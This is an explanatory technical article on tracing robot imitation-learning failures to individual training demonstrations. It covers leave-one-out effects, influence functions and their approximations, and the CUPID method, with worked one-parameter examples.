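# Tracing Robot Policy Failures to Training Demonstrations

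## What does it mean to say that a demonstration caused a failure?

Training-data attribution is the study of how a model's training items affect its later behaviour. Robots that learn by imitation learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a task, usually made while a human operator steers the arm. When the trained robot fails, its developers want to know which recordings, if any, caused the failure. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) splits every such question into the behaviour to explain, the training items that might explain it, and the measure of influence that connects them. For robots, the item is usually a whole demonstration and the behaviour is success or failure at a task.

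Suppose an operator records 150 successful demonstrations of a robot arm lifting a metal part out of a tray and setting it in a fixture. After training on them, the arm succeeds in 70 of 100 runs and drops the part on the way to the fixture in the other 30. Did training on some of the 150 demonstrations cause the drops?

### How the arm learned the job

The policy is the learned controller that maps what the arm observes to its next action. Behaviour cloning trains the policy by ordinary supervised learning. Each moment of each demonstration supplies an input (the camera images and joint positions) and a target (what the operator did next), and training adjusts the policy's parameters until its outputs are close to the targets. As Cowling (2026) describes it in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, the policy learns to predict what the demonstrator did next from the current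 sensor readings. Training includes no reward for seating a part and no penalty for dropping one.

A rollout is one run of the trained policy, on the robot or in simulation, ending in success or failure. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a method for scoring demonstrations, assigns each rollout a return of +1 for success or −1 for failure. If the success rate is *p*, the average return *J* is 2*p* − 1, so the arm that succeeds 70 per cent of the time has a *J* of 0.40.

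Some operators reach for a part from the left and others from the right. A policy that outputs a single best guess tends to learn the average of the two, which may be a motion the arm cannot safely execute. *X-DiffVLA* (2026) identifies this as the weakness of the simplest designs. Diffusion policies avoid this by generating actions from noise. During training, the software mixes a demonstrated chunk of actions (a short run of consecutive commands) with random noise, and the network learns to predict that noise. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps until a usable chunk remains. Flow matching also generates actions from noise, but the network learns to predict a different target. If *A* is the demonstrated chunk, *ε* is the noise and *τ* runs from 0 to 1, the noisy chunk is (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA*, and the network learns *A* − *ε*, the direction from the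 noise to the demonstration. Because every chunk starts from fresh noise, the same policy can act differently in the same situation.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large pretrained policy that takes images and a written instruction ("put the part in the fixture") and outputs robot actions. Most VLAs build on a vision-language model. *ActionCache* (2026) divides VLAs into models that emit discrete action tokens one at a time and models that generate continuous chunks of actions by diffusion or flow matching. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared backbones from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, freezing each pretrained backbone and training only the action-generating component on demonstrations. In such a model, deleting a demonstration can change only the trained component, so anything the backbone contributes to a failure, such as dropping the part, comes from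 other data.

### The claim is about a policy nobody has trained

To say that demonstration 37 contributed to the drops is to say something about a different policy, the one that would have come out of training on the other 149. If that policy would drop the part less often, demonstration 37 did contribute. If it would drop the part just as often, demonstration 37 did not, however clumsy the recording looks. Write *D* for the training set, *θ*(*D*) for the parameters that training on it produces, and *ξ* for the demonstration in question. The leave-one-out effect of *ξ* is then

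$$\Delta(\xi) = J\big(\pi_{\theta(D \setminus \{\xi\})}\big) - J\big(\pi_{\theta(D)}\big).$$

A positive leave-one-out effect means the policy does better without the demonstration. If removing demonstration 37 raised the success rate from 70 to 72 per cent, *J* would rise from 0.40 to 0.44, an effect of +0.04. An attribution score estimates this effect or a closely related quantity.

The definition concerns a rate of failure, but an investigator usually starts with an individual case, such as a part the robot dropped. The definition does not establish what caused that drop, because the retrained policy might have dropped the part too, from an unlucky draw of noise or for some unrelated reason. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators, compares models trained with and without some data and distinguishes that comparison from a causal claim about an individual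 case.

The same definition covers a set of demonstrations *S* if we retrain without all of *S* and compare. Murata and colleagues point out that the group effect need not equal the sum of the individual effects. If two demonstrations show the same careless grip, deleting either one may change nothing, since the policy still learns the grip from the other, while deleting both removes it.

Cowling ran an experiment of this form, but removed parts of recordings instead of whole ones. A small arm had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket, and with one diffusion policy it never left its rest pose in 96 per cent of rollouts. The demonstrations began with idle time before the operator moved. Cowling cut this out, retrained, and compared policies matched on number of demonstrations and random seed. Success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. This is about as direct as evidence gets that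 something in the training data caused a failure, though only for one task and one arm. But finding one cause does not rule out others. The test room was dimmer than the room in the recordings, and under brighter light the same policies, trained on the uncut recordings, started moving in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2 of 50, so the lighting made a difference too.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, also argue that an influence has no definite value until someone specifies the behaviour measured, the change made to the data and how the model retrains afterwards. On a small image classifier, where they could calculate the effects exactly, removing examples and giving them extra weight produced different rankings of the same examples. So two methods can give different results for demonstration 37 without either being wrong, since one may estimate the effect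 of removing it and the other the effect of giving it slightly more weight.

### Why not simply retrain?

For the arm in the example, the direct method takes 151 training runs, one with all the demonstrations and one leaving out each demonstration in turn. Results also vary between runs because training is random. In Cowling's study, four copies of SmolVLA, a compact VLA, were trained on the same 200 demonstrations and differed only in their random seed, yet they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts. Every run must therefore be repeated with many seeds to distinguish the effect of a single demonstration from variation this large. *LoRIF* (2026) describes this kind of repeated retraining on a small language model, where measuring the effects of 50 training passages took 2,550 training runs.

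With robots, measuring how good each policy is also takes time. Distinguishing a 72 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one, with a gap of two standard errors, takes roughly 4,200 rollouts of each policy. At 30 seconds per rollout, that is 35 hours of arm time per policy, not counting the time spent resetting the tray.

Retraining without each demonstration in turn is impractical for larger collections. In *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning and evaluating SmolVLA took 98 minutes per target task on one graphics card, and there were 4,500 candidate demonstrations. Leaving out each candidate in turn would occupy the card for about 306 days, for one task and one seed. Testing groups would take even longer, since there are more than 10¹⁵ ways to pick ten demonstrations out of 150. Practical methods therefore estimate the effect of leaving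 demonstrations out. Influence functions use the gradients of an already trained policy, and datamodels fit a simple predictor to the results of training on a limited number of subsets.

### Similarity, provenance and the stage that went wrong

Similarity to the failed run doesn't establish that a recording caused the failure, although searching the training set for similar recordings would be a quicker way to find possible causes. Jeong and colleagues give the example of a recording from the right scene in which the operator does something other than what the task needs. It looks highly relevant, but training on it can pull the policy away from the correct action. Li and colleagues show mathematically that a similarity score equals the exact effect of an artificial training step that ignores the example's label, which for a robot is what the operator did.

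In one *CUPID* experiment, an earlier method seems to have misidentified the cause of a policy's failures by relying on appearances. The robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion tended to occur with a particular background colour, and the policy learned to pull horizontally when the background was white. Against a white background it often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which then fell, and it succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. The earlier method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to distinguish the states of failed runs from those of successful ones. It appears to have attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present in them, rather than to the policy's learned response to the background colour.

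Provenance is the record of who made a file, when, on which robot, and what anyone has done to it since. Attribution requires provenance to establish which demonstrations were in the training set. Provenance also helps in choosing sensible groups of demonstrations to test. Cowling's recordings, for instance, came in nine batches under slightly different lighting. The log can show that a demonstration belongs to batch four, but finding out whether batch four changed the policy requires retraining the policy or estimating the result of retraining.

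In robotics, "failure attribution" commonly means finding the stage of a run that went wrong, and this is the meaning most likely to be confused with tracing a failure to demonstrations. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) uses the phrase for an analysis of 81 failed runs that looks for the earliest error from which the robot never recovered. If the robot fails to grasp an object and never picks it up, the analysis attributes the failure to grasping, not to the placement attempt that follows. *ProTracer* (2026) describes a similar search for the moment when a run goes permanently off course. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) sorts failures into those of the grasp and those of the later motion; on real-robot runs, the automatic labels were right for 49 of the 51 failures that human reviewers could clearly classify. The two meanings differ most in *ReTrace* (2026), by Yu,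 Zhu and colleagues. Their system traces a collision during plug insertion to an awkward grasp several steps earlier, but it controls the robot with a general-purpose model that received no demonstrations of the task, so there are no task demonstrations to which the failure could be traced.

For the dropped part, a stage-level diagnosis might be that the fingers closed too near the edge and the part slipped during the lift. This tells an investigator which moments of the run to examine. The question about training data is then where the policy learned to grip near the edge.

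### Why robots are harder than classifiers

When an image classifier calls a cat a dog, someone can write down the right answer and measure the classifier's error on that image. Training was meant to reduce this same kind of error, so we can use attribution to look for the training images that increased it. Agia and colleagues observe that robot imitation learning lacks both the known right answer and the match between the failure and the training error.

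Training reduces the error of single predictions on recorded observations, but success depends on hundreds of consecutive predictions, each of which changes what the robot sees next. Suppose the grip is three millimetres off at second four. The part tilts, the camera shows a tilted part that appears in no demonstration, and the policy's next command is unreliable. Theorists call this compounding error. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for smooth policies without elaborate randomness, the error in execution can exceed the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die away on their own. Diffusion policies that act in chunks can escape this result, and they did better in the paper's simulations. In systems where disturbances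 grow, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential compounding error.

The other difficulty is the missing label. No operator was steering when the part tilted, so there is no record of the right command and no prediction error to trace back. One substitute is held-out loss, the policy's error on trusted demonstrations kept out of training, but it can mislead badly. Of the policies Cowling compared over 930 rollouts, the one with the lowest held-out loss succeeded in 3 of 110. Part of that reversed ranking comes from scoring different policies over different lengths of time. The larger problem is that this was the policy that never started, and demonstrations cannot contain that failure because the operator always moved, just as 150 successful demonstrations contain no dropped parts.

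It is also not enough to know which demonstrations shaped each command. The demonstrations that taught the arm to lift influenced the lifts in the 70 successful runs as much as those in the 30 failed ones. Agia and colleagues stress that a demonstration's influence on an action does not show whether the run succeeded, so the calculation has to include the outcome separately.

### Diagnosis and curation

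Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, names two uses for tracing behaviour to demonstrations: diagnosis and curation. Diagnosis means finding the data behind an observed failure, and is the use that would matter to anyone trying to show that a robot is safe. Curation means choosing which demonstrations to keep in the training set or add to it. Nearly all the published tests concern curation. *ATHENA* (2026) scores demonstrations to curate data for a fine-tuned VLA, and *TUCO* (2026) does so to select simulated demonstrations for training alongside real ones. *CuraEval* (2026) separates three goals within curation: choosing better data than chance would, beating a policy trained on all the data, and keeping performance level with fewer demonstrations.

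A method that works well for curation may not work for diagnosis, because curation doesn't require such accurate scores. Agia and colleagues explain that a modest number of rollouts is enough for their method because it has to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones, not estimate the effect of each precisely. A ranking that is mostly right can improve a policy even if it is wrong about a particular demonstration.

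One of their experiments does come close to a diagnosis, because the researchers planted the cause themselves. An arm had to tuck a bin under a receptacle, and the training set held twice as many demonstrations of sliding the bin as of picking it up and placing it. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the policy, which only ever slid the bin, failed every time. The sliding demonstrations received unfavorable scores from the researchers' method. Every one of those recordings shows an arm completing the task, so an investigator looking through them for a bad demonstration would have found nothing wrong.

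## How does an influence function estimate a demonstration's effect without retraining?

An influence function is the rate at which a trained model changes as one training item gets slightly more weight. We can calculate that rate from the trained policy alone. Deleting a demonstration reduces its weight to zero, so multiplying the rate by that change in weight estimates the leave-one-out effect.

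Influence functions come from statistics. Jaeckel introduced a related method, the infinitesimal jackknife, in 1972. Later in the 1970s and in the 1980s, R. Dennis Cook and others used influence functions to find the observations that most affected a fitted regression. Their datasets were tiny. For example, a 1980 study by Cook and Weisberg had 24 observations and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique to neural networks, and Agia and colleagues adapted it to robot policies.

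### From a small change in weight to a removal

Behaviour cloning looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over *n* demonstrations, where *ℓ*(*ξ*; *θ*) is the loss on demonstration *ξ*:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\xi_i;\theta).$$

Each demonstration has a weight of 1/*n* in the training loss *L*(*θ*). If one demonstration *ξ* is given an extra weight *w*, the parameters *θ*(*w*) that minimise the new loss are those that minimise *L*(*θ*) + *wℓ*(*ξ*; *θ*). At *w* = 0, these are the trained parameters *θ̂*. At *w* = −1/*n*, the extra term cancels the demonstration's own contribution, so *θ*(*w*) is the result of training without it. We would have to retrain to find *θ*(−1/*n*) exactly, but we can find how fast *θ*(*w*) changes near *w* = 0 without retraining.

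The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum, so for every *w*

$$\nabla L(\theta(w)) + w\,\nabla \ell(\xi;\theta(w)) = 0.$$

As *w* changes, the parameters have to move in whatever way keeps this sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to *w* and then setting *w* = 0 gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{dw} + \nabla \ell(\xi;\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dw} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell(\xi;\hat\theta).$$

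Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at *θ̂*. To get from the parameters to some measure of the policy, *f*(*θ*), apply the chain rule:

$$\frac{df}{dw} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\xi;\hat\theta).$$

This is the influence function. Multiplying it by the change in weight, −1/*n*, turns it into an estimate of what removal would do:

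$$f(\theta(D\setminus\{\xi\})) - f(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\xi;\hat\theta).$$

The last factor, the gradient of the demonstration's loss, measures how much another training step on the demonstration would change the parameters. If the policy already reproduces demonstration 37 almost perfectly, this gradient is close to zero and so is the score, even if the policy learned its careless grip from that demonstration. Deng and colleagues list these low scores for well-fitted examples among the method's known problems.

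The inverse Hessian converts a demonstration's pull on the parameters into a change in their values. The same pull moves the parameters much less in directions where the training loss rises steeply than in directions where it is nearly flat, because a steep rise means the other demonstrations resist the change. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the resistance of the other training points.

The first factor, the gradient of the measure, converts a change in the parameters into a change in the measure. For a robot, the measure is usually the average return *J*. Investigators must estimate its gradient from rollouts, because nobody can write a formula for how the parameters affect success in the physical world.

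The meaning of an influence's sign depends on *f*. If *f* is a loss, a positive influence means that giving the item more weight does harm, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. If *f* is the return, a positive influence means that the demonstration helps, and the estimated effect of removing it is negative.

### A policy with one parameter

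Suppose a policy outputs the same number, *c*, whatever its cameras record. Its four training demonstrations have the actions 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the loss on a demonstration with action *a* is ½(*c* − *a*)². The average loss is lowest when *c* is the mean of the actions, so training gives *c* = 1.

The influence function can estimate how deleting the 4 would change *c*. The measure is *c* itself, so its gradient is 1. The gradient of the loss on the 4 is *c* − *a* = −3. Every loss has a second derivative of 1, so *H* = 1. The influence is therefore −1 × 1 × (−3) = 3, so extra weight on the 4 raises the output. Deletion changes the weight by −¼, so the predicted change in *c* is 3 × (−¼) = −0.75. Retraining on the three zeros gives *c* = 0, an actual change of −1.

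The estimate is too small because the formula uses the resistance of all four demonstrations, while deleting the 4 also removes its share of that resistance. In general, deleting action *a* from *n* demonstrations changes their mean by exactly (*c* − *a*)/(*n* − 1), and the formula gives (*c* − *a*)/*n*. The relative error is 1/*n*. With one 4 and the rest zeros, the numbers are:

| Demonstrations | Fitted action | Predicted change | Change on retraining | Relative error |
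|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −0.75 | −1 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.4 | 10% |
| 40 | 0.1 | −0.0975 | −0.1 | 2.5% |
| 150 | 0.0267 | −0.0265 | −0.0267 | 0.7% |

The error shrinks like this because every demonstration has equal weight in *c*. In ordinary linear regression, the estimate equals the true effect multiplied by 1 − *h*, where *h* is the item's leverage. Leverage runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the item's own target determines the fit at that point. In the four-demonstration example, *h* is ¼. But if only one of 150 demonstrations shows a part in the far corner of the tray, its leverage could be 0.9, however many demonstrations cover the rest of the tray. The formula would then give a tenth of the true effect. Dividing the estimate by 1 − *h* corrects it, and changes −0.75 to −1 in the four-demonstration example.

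Removing several demonstrations at once is a larger step, so the estimate is less accurate. For the constant policy, summing the estimates for *k* demonstrations gives a relative error of *k*/*n*, so the predicted effect of discarding a third of the data is a third too small. This error matters less for curation, because it scales the estimate for every set of *k* demonstrations by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged.

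### What the derivation assumes

The derivation sets the gradient of the training loss at *θ̂* to zero, so *θ̂* must be an exact minimum. The loss must also be twice differentiable, and its Hessian must be invertible.

Logistic regression with a little regularisation meets all of these conditions, and the method can find a planted cause of such a model's errors. Koh and Liang trained one on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children under ten from the data. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children. For one misclassified child, picked at random, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking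 a child.

Deep networks break all of these conditions. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum because going further is expensive and encourages overfitting (Grosse et al., *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, 2023). Where they stop, the loss may even curve downwards in some directions.

The smoothness assumption fails wherever a network has a kink, as the common ReLU activation does at zero. This failure is often the easiest to repair. When Koh and Liang applied the formula to a classifier whose loss had a kink and ignored the kink, the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removing training examples. After they replaced the kink with a smooth curve in the calculation, predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.95.

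The Hessian has no inverse when the data leave some combination of parameters undetermined. Suppose the constant policy had two parameters, *u* and *v*, and output their sum. Any pair that adds up to 1 fits the four demonstrations equally well. The training loss is flat along the line *u* + *v* = 1, so the trained values of *u* and *v* depend on where training started. Networks with millions of parameters have many such flat directions. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists initialisation first among the reasons the formula is unreliable in deep networks, because the starting point can affect the outcome more than the change in the data does.

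### Damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix

The standard fix for a Hessian with no inverse is damping, which replaces *H* with *H* + *λI*, adding a small positive number *λ* to each diagonal entry. For the policy that outputs *u* + *v*, the predicted change from deleting the 4 becomes −1.5/(2 + *λ*). With *λ* = 0.1 it is −0.71, close to the −0.75 of the one-parameter version. With *λ* = 2 it shrinks to −0.375. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters, so a larger *λ* makes the predicted changes smaller. Deng and colleagues point out that ground truth for tuning *λ* is usually unavailable, and that accuracy can drop sharply when *λ* is too small.

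Damping alone has to be large if the Hessian has strongly negative curvature, so most methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The Hessian of a network's loss has two parts. The first comes from the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output, and the second from the curvature of the network itself, multiplied by the slope of the loss at that output. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first part, which treats the output as a linear function of the parameters near *θ̂*. For losses that are convex in the output, such as squared error and cross-entropy, the matrix never has negative curvature. Its curvature can still be zero, as it is for *u* + *v*, but any positive damping then makes the matrix invertible. The matrix also requires only first derivatives of the network, which take much less computation than second derivatives.

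These repairs change what the score estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), by Bae and colleagues, shows that the damped Gauss-Newton formula approximates the solution of a different problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B_i(\theta,\hat\theta) \;+\; w\,\ell(\xi;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The term *B_i*, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the network's output on item *i* has moved from its original value. When the loss is half the squared error, *B_i* is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. So the problem starts from the trained network and changes the weight on one item, while penalising any change in the network's outputs or parameters. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function.

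For the constant policy with no damping, solving this problem at *w* = −¼ gives *c* = 0, the same as retraining. For a deep network, the solution can differ from the result of retraining. Suppose demonstration 37 came up early in training and led the policy to grip near the edge, and later demonstrations reinforced that grip. A policy trained from scratch without demonstration 37 might grip elsewhere, but reducing the demonstration's weight in the finished policy might change almost nothing, because the penalty on changed outputs holds the grip where it is. A low score would then mislead an investigator who wants to know whether the demonstration caused the drops, since that is a question about retraining.

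Damped Gauss-Newton scores are still standard. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the original formula performs poorly in practice and presents the version of Bae and colleagues as a classical alternative. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) applies this version to groups of training items and checks its estimates against the proximal Bregman response instead of a retrained model. Good agreement shows that the approximation is accurate for this substitute problem, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of leaving data out than a comparison with a retrained model would be.

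### Random projection

A Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a policy with 24 million parameters, which is small for a robot policy today, that is 576 trillion entries, or more than two petabytes of storage. Koh and Liang avoided building the full matrix by using iterative solvers that need only the product of the Hessian with a vector. They solved once for the inverse Hessian times the measure's gradient, then took the dot product of the result with each training item's gradient. Their preferred solver, LiSSA, often needs thousands of iterations on modern networks, according to Zhu and Cangelosi.

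Random projection makes the matrix small enough to invert directly. It is central to TRAK, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, developed for image and language models. TRAK treats the network as linear in its parameters around *θ̂*, so that each training item's gradient plays the part that an input plays in ordinary regression. It then multiplies every gradient, with its *p* entries, by a random matrix that reduces it to *k* entries, where *k* is far smaller than *p*. Writing *φ* for a shortened gradient and Φ for the matrix that stacks those of all the training items, the core of the score is

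$$\varphi_f^{\top}\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\,\varphi_{\xi}.$$

With *k* = 4,000, the matrix to invert has 16 million entries and fits in 64 megabytes.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma justifies the projection by guaranteeing that it approximately preserves dot products between gradients with high probability. Deng and colleagues caution that this justification needs further examination. The score also depends on a matrix inverse, and the projected matrix neglects any curvature outside the random subspace. TRAK also drops the leverage correction from the regression formula it starts with, because Park and colleagues found that the correction had little effect on their scores. That finding concerns average performance on large datasets, so it may not hold for a demonstration as isolated as the one from the far corner of the tray.

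Park and colleagues average TRAK scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, to smooth out differences that come only from the random seed. Robot researchers have tended to skip this step. Agia and colleagues used TRAK with 4,000 dimensions but only one trained policy to save computation, though they expected that averaging over more policies would make the scores more accurate. Using a single policy makes some sense for diagnosis, since the failure happened to one particular policy, but the resulting scores mix the effect of the data with random variation from one training run.

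For billion-parameter policies, *ATHENA* uses the same kind of score with damping and reduces each gradient to 4,096 dimensions using a structured projection that takes less computation. Deng and colleagues call projected gradients combined with an approximate Hessian the common recipe for large models. They also say it is unclear whether the result still approximates the leave-one-out effect after all these modifications.

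### Comparing gradients directly

The simplest approach, used by TracIn (Pruthi et al., 2020), omits the Hessian and follows the steps of training instead. One step of gradient descent on demonstration *ξ* moves the parameters by −*η*∇*ℓ*(*ξ*; *θ*), where *η* is the learning rate, which changes the measure by approximately −*η*∇*f* · ∇*ℓ*. Adding up such dot products over checkpoints saved during training gives the demonstration's score. This method does not require the policy to be at a minimum of the loss or the Hessian to be inverted. It can also detect the influence of a demonstration that mattered early in training, even if the finished policy fits it perfectly.

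But a dot product of the gradients ignores the curvature of the training loss, which reflects how strongly the other demonstrations constrain the parameters. Suppose the curvature is 100 along the direction that governs lifting, which every demonstration constrains, and 1 along the direction that governs where to grip. If a demonstration's gradient is (10, 2) and the gradient of the measure is (10, −2), their dot product is 100 − 4 = 96. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 1 − 4 = −3, which has the opposite sign. In the dot product, the lifting motion that all the recordings share outweighs the disagreement about the grip, which is what matters when the robot drops a part. Heavy damping has a similar effect. With *λ* = 10 the score is about +0.5, and as *λ* grows the damped formula becomes proportional to the dot product. *Steering by Influence* (2026) similarly describes the benefit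 of keeping the curvature as favouring specific influences over directions that disturb the model broadly.

Koh and Liang observed this problem in a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a given 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt, even though many of the harmful images were 7s. Searching for harmful demonstrations among 150 successful ones poses a similar problem, because they all show the same task and their gradients may largely agree.

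### The likelihood of a generated action

To trace a robot's actions to demonstrations, Agia and colleagues use the log-probability that the policy assigns to an action it took, log *π*(*a*′ | *s*′), where *s*′ is what the robot observed. This is easy to compute for some policies. A VLA that emits discrete action tokens outputs a probability for each token. If a policy outputs a best guess plus noise of a fixed size, its log-probability is minus the squared error, up to constants.

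Diffusion and flow-matching policies have no such formula, because many draws of noise, and many paths from noise to action, could lead to nearly the same action. Calculating the probability of that action means accounting for all of them, and the influence function also needs the gradient of the result.

The denoising loss used in training can substitute for an action's log-probability because it is proportional to a bound on that log-probability. To compute the loss, software adds random noise to the action that the robot executed, and the network predicts that noise, as in training. If the network predicts it well, the action resembles those that the policy tends to produce. The correct answer is the added noise, so no expert has to say what the robot should have done. The loss can therefore be computed for the actions of a failed run too, where it measures how typical an action is of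 the policy, not whether the action was correct.

Agia and colleagues tried this substitution and found that it worked poorly. The training moments with the highest scores rarely resembled the moments of the rollout that they were supposed to explain. The researchers instead adopted a function that Zheng and colleagues had proposed for image generators, the average squared size of the network's noise prediction:

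$$q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\varepsilon_\theta(\text{noisy } a,\, s)\rVert^2 .$$

The quantity *q* is the denoising loss with the true noise left out. It replaced both the log-probability of the robot's action and the loss on the demonstration, with the average estimated from 64 random draws of noise. This choice is strange because the policy never trained on *q*, and the derivation above gives no reason to prefer it. The argument for it is mostly empirical. In image generators, scores computed with *q* match the effect of removing training data better than scores computed with the real loss. Using *q* also takes little compute, requiring only one gradient for each training or rollout sample. The image results don't establish whether the advantage carries over to robot actions. Poor resemblance between moments is not conclusive evidence against the original loss either, because similarity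 is not the same as influence.

*ATHENA* adapts the idea to π0, a flow-matching VLA with 3.3 billion parameters. It replaces the log-probability with the average squared size of the direction that the network predicts. On the demonstration side, however, its derivation keeps the ordinary training loss, which is the squared error of that prediction. This is closer to the original formula, in which the last factor is the gradient of whatever loss the policy was trained on. But Agia and colleagues use the same function on both sides, so an action's score with itself can never be negative, and training on an action always counts as making it more likely. Using different functions, as *ATHENA* does, removes that guarantee.

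## How is a failed run of many actions traced to demonstrations?

The influence function can trace one action to the demonstrations that made it more likely. But a dropped part results from hundreds of actions, and no record shows which one was the mistake. CUPID (short for "curating performance-influencing demonstrations") uses the outcome of the whole run, so it doesn't need to find the mistake. For each demonstration, it adds up the influence on every action in a run, then multiplies the total by +1 if the robot succeeded or −1 if it failed. The average of these signed totals over a few dozen runs estimates how the demonstration affects the policy's return.

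### From single actions to the outcome

Agia and colleagues define two kinds of influence. Action influence connects one moment of a demonstration, when the operator observed *s* and did *a*, to one moment of a rollout, when the robot observed *s*′ and did *a*′:

$$\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big) = -\nabla \log \pi(a'\mid s')^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(s,a).$$

This is the ordinary influence function with the log-probability of the robot's action as the measure. A positive value means that giving the operator's moment more weight in training would make the robot's action more likely.

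Performance influence is the rate at which the average return changes as a whole demonstration *ξ* gets extra weight *w*:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{dJ}{dw}\bigg|_{w=0} = -\nabla J^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\xi).$$

Every term in the first formula comes from the trained policy and the demonstrations. The second formula also contains the gradient of *J*, which depends on friction, contact and everything else that affects whether a part stays in the gripper.

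A technique from reinforcement learning, the log-derivative trick, makes it possible to estimate that gradient from rollouts. The average return is a sum over all possible rollouts *τ*, each with probability *p*(*τ*) and return *R*(*τ*). A change in the parameters alters how likely each rollout is, but a given rollout still succeeds or fails as before. The gradient of *J* is therefore the sum of *R*(*τ*)∇*p*(*τ*). Because ∇log *p* equals ∇*p*/*p*, we can write ∇*p* as *p*∇log *p*, which turns the sum into an average over rollouts:

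$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log p(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of a rollout is a long product. It contains the probability of the starting scene and, for every step, the probability that the policy chose the action and the probability that the world responded as it did. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on the parameters. The unknown physics disappears on differentiation:

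$$\nabla \log p(\tau) = \sum_{(s',a')\in\tau} \nabla \log \pi(a'\mid s').$$

The physics still affects the estimate, because real rollouts determine which actions and outcomes go into the average. Substituting the last two equations into the definition of performance influence, with the demonstration's loss written as an average over its *T* moments, gives the result that CUPID rests on:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigg[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Bigg].$$

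The proof requires the same assumptions as the influence function, and also assumes that every demonstration has the same length. A second version of the result, for demonstrations of different lengths, drops the 1/*T*. Longer demonstrations then count for more, as they do in a training loss that weights every moment equally.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the policy on all the demonstrations.
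2. Run it *m* times, recording what the robot observed and did and whether it succeeded.
3. Calculate the action influence of every demonstrated moment on every action in the rollouts.
4. For each demonstration, add up the action influences within each rollout, multiply the sum by *R*(*τ*)/*T*, and average over the rollouts.
5. Delete the *k* demonstrations with the lowest scores, or add the *k* new ones with the highest, and retrain.

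The third step takes less computation than it seems to, because the double sum factorises. Software can first add up the gradients within each rollout and within each demonstration, then compute only one product for each rollout-demonstration pair. Even so, Agia and colleagues estimate that scoring a whole dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy.

The last step assumes that the effects of demonstrations add up. *TUCO*, which builds on CUPID, records each demonstration's influence on each rollout separately instead of keeping only the total. One demonstration might help mainly in rollouts where the part lies on the left, and another in rollouts where it lies on the right. If their totals are equal, ranking by total treats them like two near-copies, although together they would teach the policy more than near-copies would.

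### Two rollouts of the one-parameter policy

The policy trained on the actions 0, 0, 0 and 4 shows how the sign of the action influence works. Its fitted output is *c* = 1. Suppose it now adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, so that its actions vary, and each rollout is a single action. The log-probability of an action *a*′ is −½(*a*′ − *c*)² plus a constant, and its gradient at the fitted value is *a*′ − 1. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the loss on a demonstration with action *a* is 1 − *a*. The action influence is therefore (*a*′ − 1)(*a* − 1).

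In one rollout the policy takes action 2 and fails. In another it takes action 0 and succeeds.

| Rollout | Return | Action influence of the 4 | Action influence of each 0 | Signed value for the 4 | Signed value for each 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 2 | −1 | +3 | −1 | −3 | +1 |
| Action 0 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Average | | | | −3 | +1 |

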